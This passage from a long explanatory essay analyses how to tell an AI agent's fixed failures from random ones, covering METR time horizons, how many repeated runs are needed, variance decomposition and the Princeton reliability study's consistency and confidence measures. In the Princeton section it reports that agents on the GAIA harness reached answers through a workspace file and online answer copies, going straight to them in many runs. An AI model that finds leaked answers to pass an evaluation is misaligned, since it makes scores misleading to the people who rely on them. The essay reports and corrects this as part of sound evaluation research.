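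Errors in the estimated task lengths would have to be very large to explain the whole split. If GPT-5 had a single half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would have a good chance of six straight successes only on tasks shorter than 23 minutes, and of six straight failures only on tasks longer than seven hours. The estimates for two thirds of the tasks in the band would have to be wrong by a factor of about four or five. It seems more likely that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an AI, as Kwa and colleagues report. In any case, users choosing what to delegate seldom know within a factor of four how long a task would take a person.

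Researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this variation with item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. A few very hard tasks lower the average success rate so much that the agent reaches 80 percent only on extremely short tasks.

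Moss concluded that METR's published 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. People who work with METR objected in the comments. One pointed out that METR's curve already averages over both easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had measured only typical tasks. A statistician who had built a similar model got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans for differences in difficulty. None of them disputed that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

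### What later data add

Nguyen and Fithian offer the broadest evidence that GPT-5 is not a special case. They reanalysed METR's public results for 26 AIs, grouping repeated runs by the same AI on the same task. In 83 percent of these groups, the AI either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if task length alone determined the chance of success.

The two percentages are closer together than those for GPT-5 because they cover tasks of every length. A strong AI nearly always solves tasks that take a person a few seconds, and a weak one nearly always fails tasks that take a day, so many sets would be unanimous under any theory. METR chose tasks with lengths around GPT-5's horizon, where length is least useful for predicting the result. Nguyen and Fithian don't break down the 83 percent by AI or by length, so we can't tell from it whether newer agents'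 hardest tasks split in the same way.

They also find that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are, on average, hardly any harder for the AIs. They estimate that an AI needs to improve much less to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For an agent whose horizon is between about 2 and 30 minutes, the kind of task probably matters much more than its length.

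METR's thirds are approximate, and they describe one model on tasks in one length band. METR's published answer doesn't give the number of tasks in that band, and it may be small. By shash42's count, the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, and 6 of them took more than two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours and none of those 6. The logistic curve smoothed out this sudden drop and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. shash42 suspects that the subject matter caused the drop, since most of the 6 were cybersecurity contests, a field in which AI companies were then wary of training their models. If so, a user could have predicted these failures from the tasks' topic but not from their length.

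The same calculation is possible for newer models, because METR publishes its raw data and a chart showing how often each model solved each task. But the suite no longer measures the strongest models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A split into thirds at that length would be based on very few tasks.

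Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update to METR's tests on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgment. In one of these, the models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. People may have to grade open-ended runs, and two graders who disagree can make a fixed failure look random.

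The trend in horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

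## How many runs show that a failure is fixed

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran versions of a small coding agent between 6 and 31 times on each of 263 tasks. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, and each task was to fix a reported problem in a public Python project. For 59 percent of the tasks, no version succeeded in any of its runs.

An agent may fail every run of a task because the task is broken, so Nguyen tested the grader first. On every task, the grader accepted the known correct fix and rejected an empty submission. In 93 percent of the failed runs, the agent submitted a fix that the tests rejected. It ran out of time in only 0.4 percent.

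Nguyen ran the unchanged agent eight times on each task in a set of 128. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. The runs came from two sessions of four, and the number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between the sessions. Two modified versions of the agent then made a combined eight more runs per task, and 76 tasks were still unsolved after all 16 runs.

Nguyen warns that an agent that never solves a task in a set of runs may still be able to solve it. If an agent solves a task in one of ten runs on average, it has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight times in a row, which would look like a fixed failure. The chance of failing 16 times in a row is still 19 percent.

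### What a few runs show about one task

When all n runs of a task fail, a common standard is to rule out only the values of p, the probability of success, that would produce such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining value solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. If all n runs succeed, the lowest remaining value solves $p^n = 0.05$.

| Runs, all with the same result | Highest p after only failures | Lowest p after only successes |
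|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 16 | 17% | 83% |
| 31 | 9% | 91% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

Six successes in six runs are therefore compatible with a p as low as 0.61. The user in the worked example needed p above 2/3 for delegation to be worthwhile, and by this standard would have to see eight successes in a row. An agent with p = 0.9 on a task succeeds in all six runs only 53 percent of the time, so nearly half of such tasks would miss the "always" group and count as "sometimes".

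If all n runs fail and n is more than a handful, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. Halving that limit takes twice as many runs, which soon becomes expensive when an agent works for hours on each task.

### Why few runs exaggerate the split

After one run, every task looks like a fixed success or a fixed failure. With more runs, the share of tasks that the agent has always solved and the share that it has never solved can fall but not rise. After n runs, these shares are on average pass^n and 1 − pass@n.

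If an agent's values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost none of its failures would be fixed. Yet after two runs per task, a tester would on average see a third of the tasks solved twice, a third once and a third never, which looks just like GPT-5's split on two-hour tasks. After six runs, the number METR uses, the same agent would on average have solved only 14 percent of the tasks every time and 14 percent never, with mixed results on the other 71 percent. GPT-5's split is informative because it comes from six runs per task.

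The "never" group shrank only slowly in Nguyen's record. It fell from 83 to 76 tasks. In a separate set of 48 tasks, the unchanged agent failed 34 in all six runs, and 28 remained unsolved after 24 runs per task across all versions of the agent.

### Splitting the variance

Milletarì and Kundu treat a test as two random draws. The tester first draws a task, which has some success probability p for this agent, and the agent then succeeds with that probability. Their framework assumes nothing about how p is distributed over tasks except that it has a mean μ and a variance. The variance of a single result then has two parts:

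$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)].$$

Var(p) is the variance between tasks, which comes from some tasks being harder than others. E[p(1 − p)] is the variance within tasks, which comes from chance differences between runs of the same task. The mixed agent's total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.167 between tasks and 0.083 within them.

Agreement between runs, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If μ is the average success rate, the formulas from the worked example give an expected chance of success on the next run of μ + ρ(1 − μ) after one success and μ(1 − ρ) after one failure. In Nguyen's set of 128 tasks, the agent succeeded on 20 percent of its runs, and variance within tasks was 34 percent of the total, so ρ was about 0.66. One success on a task therefore raises the expected chance of success on the next run from 20 percent to about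 73 percent, and one failure lowers it to about 7 percent.

Testers have to estimate agreement from observed success rates, which vary more than the true values of p because luck adds to the differences. Even the coin-flip agent would seem to find some tasks easier than others after five runs. The tester therefore has to subtract this sampling noise. If the agent succeeded in $c_i$ of n runs on task i, and there are M tasks, the calculation is

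$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{c_i(n-c_i)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad B = s^2 - \frac{W}{n}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{B}{B+W}.$$

W estimates the within-task part. s² is the variance of the observed rates $c_i/n$ (with M − 1 in the denominator), and B is what remains of it after the subtraction. Here is an example with ten tasks and five runs each, where 1 is a success:

| Task | Runs 1 to 5 | Observed rate | Contribution to W |
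|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0 1 0 1 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions in the last column average 0.10, so W = 0.10. The variance of the observed rates is 0.189. Subtracting 0.10/5 = 0.02 from this variance gives B = 0.169, so agreement is 0.169/0.269, or 0.63. With only ten tasks, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 either way.

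A tester who stopped after two runs would have counted four tasks as "always" and four as "never", instead of three of each. The estimate of agreement would still have been 0.63. Without the subtraction, it would have been 0.69 after two runs and 0.65 after five.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) report a drift of this kind in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that calls for web searches, calculations and other tools. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest level, their estimate of agreement fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. They correctly explain that using only a few runs overstates the differences between questions. They recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

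But their formula for the between-task part is the plain variance of the observed rates, which includes the noise. Based on the result at 64 runs, that noise alone would produce an estimate of 0.64 at two runs and 0.58 at eight, close to the reported 0.65 and 0.59. Subtracting the noise would have removed most of the drift without extra runs, although extra runs would still narrow the margin of error.

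Agreement can also be low when repeated runs rarely end differently. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 6.6 percent and an agreement of 0.30, which Mustahsan and colleagues class as poor reliability. On the easiest level, GPT-5 had an average of 62 percent and an agreement of 0.77, which they class as good. Yet the variances imply that two runs of the same question ended differently about 9 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 11 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs differed slightly less often because it nearly always failed. Its agreement was low because its rare successes seldom repeated. After one success, the chance of another on the same question was about 35 percent for GPT-4o and 91 percent for GPT-5.

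### What other tasks reveal about this one

The bounds for a single task don't use what the tester knows about the agent's other tasks. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at most of those, six successes in a row are much stronger evidence of a high p than they would be for an agent whose results vary from run to run on every task.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, make use of this by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With mean μ and agreement ρ, the best estimate of p after c successes in n runs is

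$$\frac{\kappa\mu + c}{\kappa + n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The agent's results on other tasks count as κ extra runs at its average success rate. If an agent with a 50 percent average has just succeeded six times out of six, the estimate of p is 0.96 when its agreement is 0.67 (κ = 0.5) and 0.80 when its agreement is 0.2 (κ = 4).

We can test the formula on Nguyen's record. With a mean of 0.195 and an agreement of 0.66, the formula predicts an average p of 1.2 percent for tasks with no successes in eight runs. There were 83 such tasks, and modified versions of the agent later succeeded in 10 of 664 runs on them, or 1.5 percent. The modifications might have changed p, but Nguyen could not confirm that either version was better than the original.

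Those ten successes also limit how many of the 83 failures were random. If every one of these tasks had p = 0.1, the 664 runs should have produced about 66 successes. A mix of about a dozen tasks with p = 0.1 and 71 that the agent can never solve would be expected to produce ten successes spread over seven tasks, which is what Nguyen observed. In that case, about five of the 76 tasks still unsolved after 16 runs would have p = 0.1, but a tester couldn't identify them from the results. Most of the 83 failures are therefore fixed, even though 16 runs can't establish this for any one task.

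Some models show no random failures even in a very long test. Shen and colleagues ran six language models 1,024 times on each of 1,418 questions. One of them, the small model Qwen2.5-3B, got each question in a biology set either right all 1,024 times or wrong all 1,024 times. Agent tasks have many more steps than these single questions, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

### How far a single-run score moves

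SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on it, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With identical settings, Devstral-2 scored anywhere from 60.6 to 66.6 percent. A developer who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after could easily have seen a three-point gain that the change didn't cause.

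When the tasks stay the same, only the within-task part moves the score, and the standard deviation from one run of the benchmark to the next is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{M}}.$$

On 500 tasks this is 2.2 points for the coin-flip agent and zero for the fixed-half agent. Scores on smaller tests vary more. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), a study of robot control, drew samples of six runs per task from a pool of 50 runs on 54 task variants, and 95 percent of the average scores fell between 30.7 and 38.5.

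Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many times each of two agents must run the whole benchmark to detect a real difference Δ between them. For an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

The σ in this formula is uncertain when it is estimated from ten total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating it from the results on individual questions instead. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual results.

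This probably explains why Bjarnason and colleagues report a σ of 0.7 points at the normal temperature and 1.2 at zero for Qwen3-32B in one harness, as if removing the deliberate randomness had made the scores less stable. Their pass@5 and pass^5 imply that about 22 or 23 percent of tasks had mixed results over five runs at either temperature. That puts σ between 0.9 and 1.2 points for both, so the 0.7 was probably low by chance. Their most favourable estimate, that 8 runs can be enough to detect a one-point difference, rests on that 0.7. With the corrected range, it takes 15 to 22 runs.

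A harness can also change what kind of failures a model has. In the same data, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks on average with the nano-agent harness and had mixed results over five runs on 27 percent. With the R2E-Gym harness, it solved 34.9 percent and had mixed results on 48 percent. Agreement was between 0.65 and 0.77 in nano-agent and between 0.37 and 0.58 in R2E-Gym, depending on how the successes were divided among the mixed tasks. Someone who moved from nano-agent to R2E-Gym would get fewer successes and learn less from each one.

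Settings that users control have similar effects. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the model, its instructions, its time limit and other settings, and ran each of 432 combinations five times on four scientific tasks. On an RNA-folding task, 72 percent of the combinations submitted an answer before the time limit in some runs but not in others, compared with 18 percent on a set of astronomy questions. So a failure to finish can be fixed under one set of instructions and random under another.

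### More tasks or more runs

A tester with a limited budget can try many tasks once or a few tasks many times. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, Milletarì and Kundu's framework gives the variance of the average score for M tasks with n runs each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{Mn}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. For a fixed total number of runs, the average is therefore most precise with as many tasks as possible and one run of each, as Mustahsan and colleagues point out. But one run per task can't separate fixed failures from random ones. For the mixed agent and a budget of 600 runs, the choice looks like this:

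| How the 600 runs are spread | Standard error of the average | Chance that a task with p = 0.5 looks fixed | Chance that a task with p = 0.1 looks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 points | 100% | 90% |
| 100 tasks, 6 runs each | 4.2 points | 3% | 53% |
| 20 tasks, 30 runs each | 9.2 points | almost 0% | 4% |

Testers who run each task several times can easily overstate their precision by counting every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

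The first term of the formula disappears when the tester cares only about the tasks in the test. This applies to the user in the worked example, whose same 100 tasks come back every month, so that user gains only from more runs.

One of Nguyen's modified agents succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, against 97 for the original on the same 128 tasks. The difference was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from chance differences between runs, so the modified agent was very probably better on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. A test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance. Thousands more runs on the same tasks would not have shown whether the gain extended to other projects.

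Running each task more times helps more when a tester compares two similar agents on the same tasks, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and much of the variation between tasks cancels out. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two versions of a model that was still in training and found that the choice of tasks created about a sixth as much uncertainty as running each task only once. Averaging 36 runs per task would let a tester detect differences about a quarter as large as one run per task would.

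A tester can also give some tasks more runs than others. Shen and colleagues run every task a few times, then concentrate the remaining runs on the tasks whose results vary most. For budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance of the average score by 13 to 34 percent compared with spreading the runs evenly. *JustRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, applies the same idea to 42 tasks. Its score varies less with 111 runs weighted towards the 23 most variable tasks than with 126 runs spread evenly.

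This saves runs on the tasks that matter for finding fixed failures. A task that fails in every early run adds little to the uncertainty of the average, so it gets few further runs, but ruling out p = 0.1 takes 29 failures in a row. Those extra runs might be useful to a user who can easily check results, since even an occasional success would be worth having, but not to one who can't, because a task with p = 0.1 is then as unfit to delegate as one with p = 0.

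## The Princeton study: scoring consistency apart from accuracy

Accuracy can't separate fixed failures from random ones, so Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to score repeatability separately. They propose twelve measures in four groups (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and describe all twelve as "independent of raw accuracy". Two of the measures relate directly to fixed and random failures. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, and discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident after its successes than after its failures.

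### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, some with attached files, and each question has one short correct answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the 26 verified tasks.

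The design calls for five runs of every task at temperature zero. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their providers' default settings. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and other models may therefore come partly from the settings. Rabanser and colleagues caution that temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

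After releasing a preprint, the group audited its GAIA harness. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, lists three ways agents could get the correct answers. A file in the workspace contained them, a folder name revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were online, where the agent went straight to them in many runs. The group also found that missing software had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, a fixed failure that a better model would not have cured. The group corrected these problems for the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

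### The formula and its correction

If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded, an agent's outcome consistency over T tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent grants the same refund request three times out of five, which gives a score of 0.04 for that task. In the earlier example of ten tasks with five runs each, six tasks had the same result in every run, two had one run that differed and two split three to two. The average score is (6 + 0.72 + 0.08)/10, or 0.68.

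The preprint used a different formula. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the score for one task as

$$1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, with negative results raised to 0. Here σ̂² is the sample variance of the K results, which divides by K − 1 instead of K. For pass-or-fail results, it always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the fraction was therefore 1.25 on every task with mixed results, and the score was −0.25, which became 0. A task solved four times out of five got the same zero as a task solved three times out of five. In effect, the preprint's score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is 0.60 in the ten-task example.

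Four readers independently reported the mistake. The Princeton team attributes it to using the sample variance and describes the fix as switching to the population variance, which divides by K. That change alone would not have helped, because the fraction would be exactly 1 on every mixed task and the score would still be zero. A second change restored the scale by dividing by 0.25, the largest variance any task can have, instead of by p̂(1 − p̂).

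The old denominator was the largest variance possible at a given success rate, and dividing by it was meant to remove the effect of accuracy. An appendix to the final paper still describes the score this way. But the success rate of a pass-or-fail task completely determines the variance of its results, so the division leaves nothing to measure. Consistency can be separated from success rate only by comparing tasks.

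### How the score treats random failures

For a task with success probability p and K runs, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

The second term comes from luck. Five runs of a task with p = 0.5 can't split evenly and are often lopsided, so the coin-flip agent scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The first term causes a bigger problem, because it rises as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction.

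| Agent | Accuracy | Expected outcome consistency, five runs | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-half agent | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed agent | 50% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Coin-flip agent | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| p = 0.9 on every task | 90% | 0.71 | 0 |
| p = 0.99 on every task | 99% | 0.97 | 0 |

An agent with p = 0.9 on every task gets about the same consistency score as the mixed agent, although its failures are all random and two thirds of the mixed agent's are fixed. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 on every task would raise outcome consistency from 0.20 to 0.71 without making any failure more repeatable. The score is also the same for p and 1 − p, so an agent that fails at random on 90 percent of its runs also gets 0.71.

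The claim that the score is independent of accuracy is therefore only partly true. An agent whose failures are all fixed scores 1 at any accuracy, but only an agent of middling accuracy can get a low score. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the measure with two agents that are both 60 percent accurate, one with only fixed failures and one with the same chance of success on every task. Their expected scores are 1 and 0.23, so the measure clearly distinguishes them. At 95 percent accuracy, the expected scores would be 1 and 0.85.

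Agreement between runs allows for this by comparing tasks. If μ is the agent's accuracy and C₀ is the score it would get if p were μ on every task, then approximately

$$\rho = \frac{C - C_0}{1 - C_0}, \qquad C_0 = 1 - 4\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Agreement is how far the score has risen from C₀ towards 1. Outcome consistency is still useful for working out how often two runs of the same task will end differently. With five runs, that share is 0.625 × (1 − C). Agreement is the better measure of how well one run's result predicts the next.

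### How consistent the agents were

According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The last two columns of this table are calculated with the formulas above, assuming five runs per task.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | C₀, if p were equal on all tasks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
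| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| The agent ranked first for reliability | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| The most accurate agent | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and least accurate model in the study, shares the top consistency score with three agents that are at least five times as accurate, mostly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues notice the same effect between GAIA's difficulty levels, where some models are more consistent on harder questions, probably because they fail them every time. The effect may also contribute to the study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

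The study mainly concludes that accuracy rose steeply over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. The formula for outcome consistency exaggerates this contrast. On GAIA, the seven agents below 35 percent accuracy average 0.71 on outcome consistency, and the eight above 45 percent average 0.77. The same two groups average about 0.54 and 0.68 on agreement, a gap more than twice as wide.

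But one comparison supports the study's conclusion regardless of the measure. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8 percent of GAIA questions correctly, almost twice the 33.2 percent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and the GAIA results. The formula hardly favours either model because their accuracies are about equally far from 50 percent. Yet outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, and two runs of the same question by GPT-5.5 still ended differently about a quarter of the time.

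On τ-bench, the published figures allow a closer look. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5 percent. That matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks, and no number of successes in 130 runs would produce it. The figures in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fit three runs per task, so these scores probably don't come from the five runs that the paper describes. With three runs, every mixed task scores 0.11 and the coin-flip agent scores 0.33 on average. This makes it possible to work back from the scores to the number of tasks in each group:

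| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks solved in some runs but not all | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Share of failures that fell on tasks never solved | 77 to 87% | 68 to 77% | 38 to 56% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest consistency score of the three but the smallest share of failures that repeated on every try, so its high score doesn't mean that its failures are easy to learn. The data is limited, though, since GPT-5.5 failed only 16 runs and had only three tries at each task.

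The group also checked whether agents take the same steps each time. On GAIA, all 15 agents score higher for using the same mix of actions than for taking them in the same order (0.89 and 0.75 for the agent ranked first). Rabanser and colleagues see the gap as a weakness in planning. Some of it is unavoidable, however, because runs with different actions can't follow the same sequence, while runs with the same actions can still differ in order. A different route also does no harm to a user who only wants the right answer.

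Changing the wording of a task had a larger effect on some agents. GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. On GAIA it ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the worst-affected agent's accuracy fell by about a third. Some failures that look fixed may therefore depend on the wording. The ratio doesn't show how many, because it compares two averages, and an agent that gained as many tasks from the rewording as it lost would still score 1.

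### Confidence after the work

After an agent finished a task, the researchers gave it the record of its work and asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can't inspect a model's internal probabilities but can ask it for a rating.

The study evaluates these numbers in two ways. Calibration compares the stated confidence with the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the results it gives 80 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. If an agent is right half of the time and always reports 50 percent, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a user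 decide which results to trust. If it reports 91 percent after every success and 90 percent after every failure, it is badly calibrated, but a user who knew this could separate the successes from the failures perfectly.

Newer models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, though every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved less. Rabanser and colleagues report some improvement on τ-bench but stagnation or decline on GAIA. They suggest that the simulated customer's reactions on τ-bench help agents judge how they are doing, while the difficulties agents meet on the open web in GAIA are harder to anticipate. Even on τ-bench, discarding the least confident results improved most models' accuracy no more than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

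On GAIA, discrimination scores range from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72, GPT-5.2 0.57 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.41. Claude 3 Haiku's score is below chance, which means it tended to report more confidence when it had failed than when it had succeeded.

The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's reported confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). This score also rises with accuracy. GPT-5.5 gets 0.844 on τ-bench. It would have got 0.837 by reporting its average success rate, 79.5 percent, after every run, which would not have helped the user find the failures.

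### When confidence makes random failures manageable

Good discrimination would be most valuable with random failures, because a user can't learn to avoid these by choosing tasks. If the coin-flip agent reports high confidence after 80 percent of its successes and 20 percent of its failures, and low confidence otherwise, its discrimination is 0.8. In the worked example, a success gains 1 and an unnoticed failure loses 2. With those payoffs, a user who accepts only the high-confidence results from ten runs gets four good results and one bad one, for a gain of 2. Accepting all ten would have lost 5.

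With a discrimination of 0.57 on the same two-level pattern, only 57 percent of the accepted results would be correct, which is below the two thirds that the user needs to break even. Discrimination here takes the place of the user's check, so if an agent reliably recognised its own failures, the user could just rerun it when it failed.

The study's discrimination score, however, pools results from different tasks. An agent can score well by recognising that some tasks are hard for it, even if it can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The coin-flip agent's user needs it to tell those runs apart. GPT-5.5's 62 successes and 16 failures on τ-bench form 992 pairs of a success and a failure, but only ten of those pairs come from the same task. Its score of 0.72 is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can recognise its random failures. Comparing confidence only within tasks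 that had mixed results would test this, but would take many more runs.

Because the agent rates its confidence only after finishing a task, the rating also can't help the user decide whether to delegate that task. It can still help the user notice a failure sooner. On GAIA, where the agent only produces an answer, the user can discard a doubtful one, but on τ-bench the agent may already have cancelled a flight or issued a refund.

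### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Separate measures of reliability may become unnecessary if models keep improving, because an agent that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100 percent accuracy, but they say present agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so because researchers keep building harder benchmarks. They argue that until agents are perfect, the difference between fixed and random failures matters because a developer can investigate and put safeguards around only the fixed ones.

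The worked example can be used to judge how close to perfect an agent must be before it stops mattering whether its failures are fixed or random. If a failure does L times as much harm as a success does good, and the agent's accuracy is μ, the average harm from failures is L(1 − μ) per delegated task, measured in units of one success. Knowing exactly which tasks will fail can't benefit the user by more than that. With L = 2 and an accuracy of 99 percent, the benefit is at most 0.02 per task, so hardly anyone would care whether the failures were fixed or random. With L = 100 the limit is 1, which is more than the agent's successes are worth. The objection therefore holds well below 100 percent accuracy if mistakes are minor, but not even at 99 percent if they are serious.

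Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan come to a similar view in *New Paper*, a post that accompanied the preprint, where they list three ways they could be wrong. One is that users may tolerate unpredictable errors once these are rare enough. They answer that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. In the example, those are the break-even accuracies when a failure loses about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a success gains. Much ordinary work has lower stakes, and the argument for treating reliability separately is weaker there.

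They also concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They settled the list before running any experiments to keep their expectations from influencing it. This protects against picking measures that happen to show slow progress, but it doesn't ensure that each one measures what its name suggests. Outcome consistency, for example, depends on accuracy.

Reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent reliability will be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. In the final results, the four most accurate agents succeed on 75 to 80 percent of tasks across the two benchmarks. Their outcome consistency scores range from 0.81 to 0.87, and no other agent scores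 above 0.80. This fits the objection that reliability increases with capability, although the consistency formula itself accounts for some of the pattern.

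## Workplace tasks: the same task repeated and the same kind of task varied

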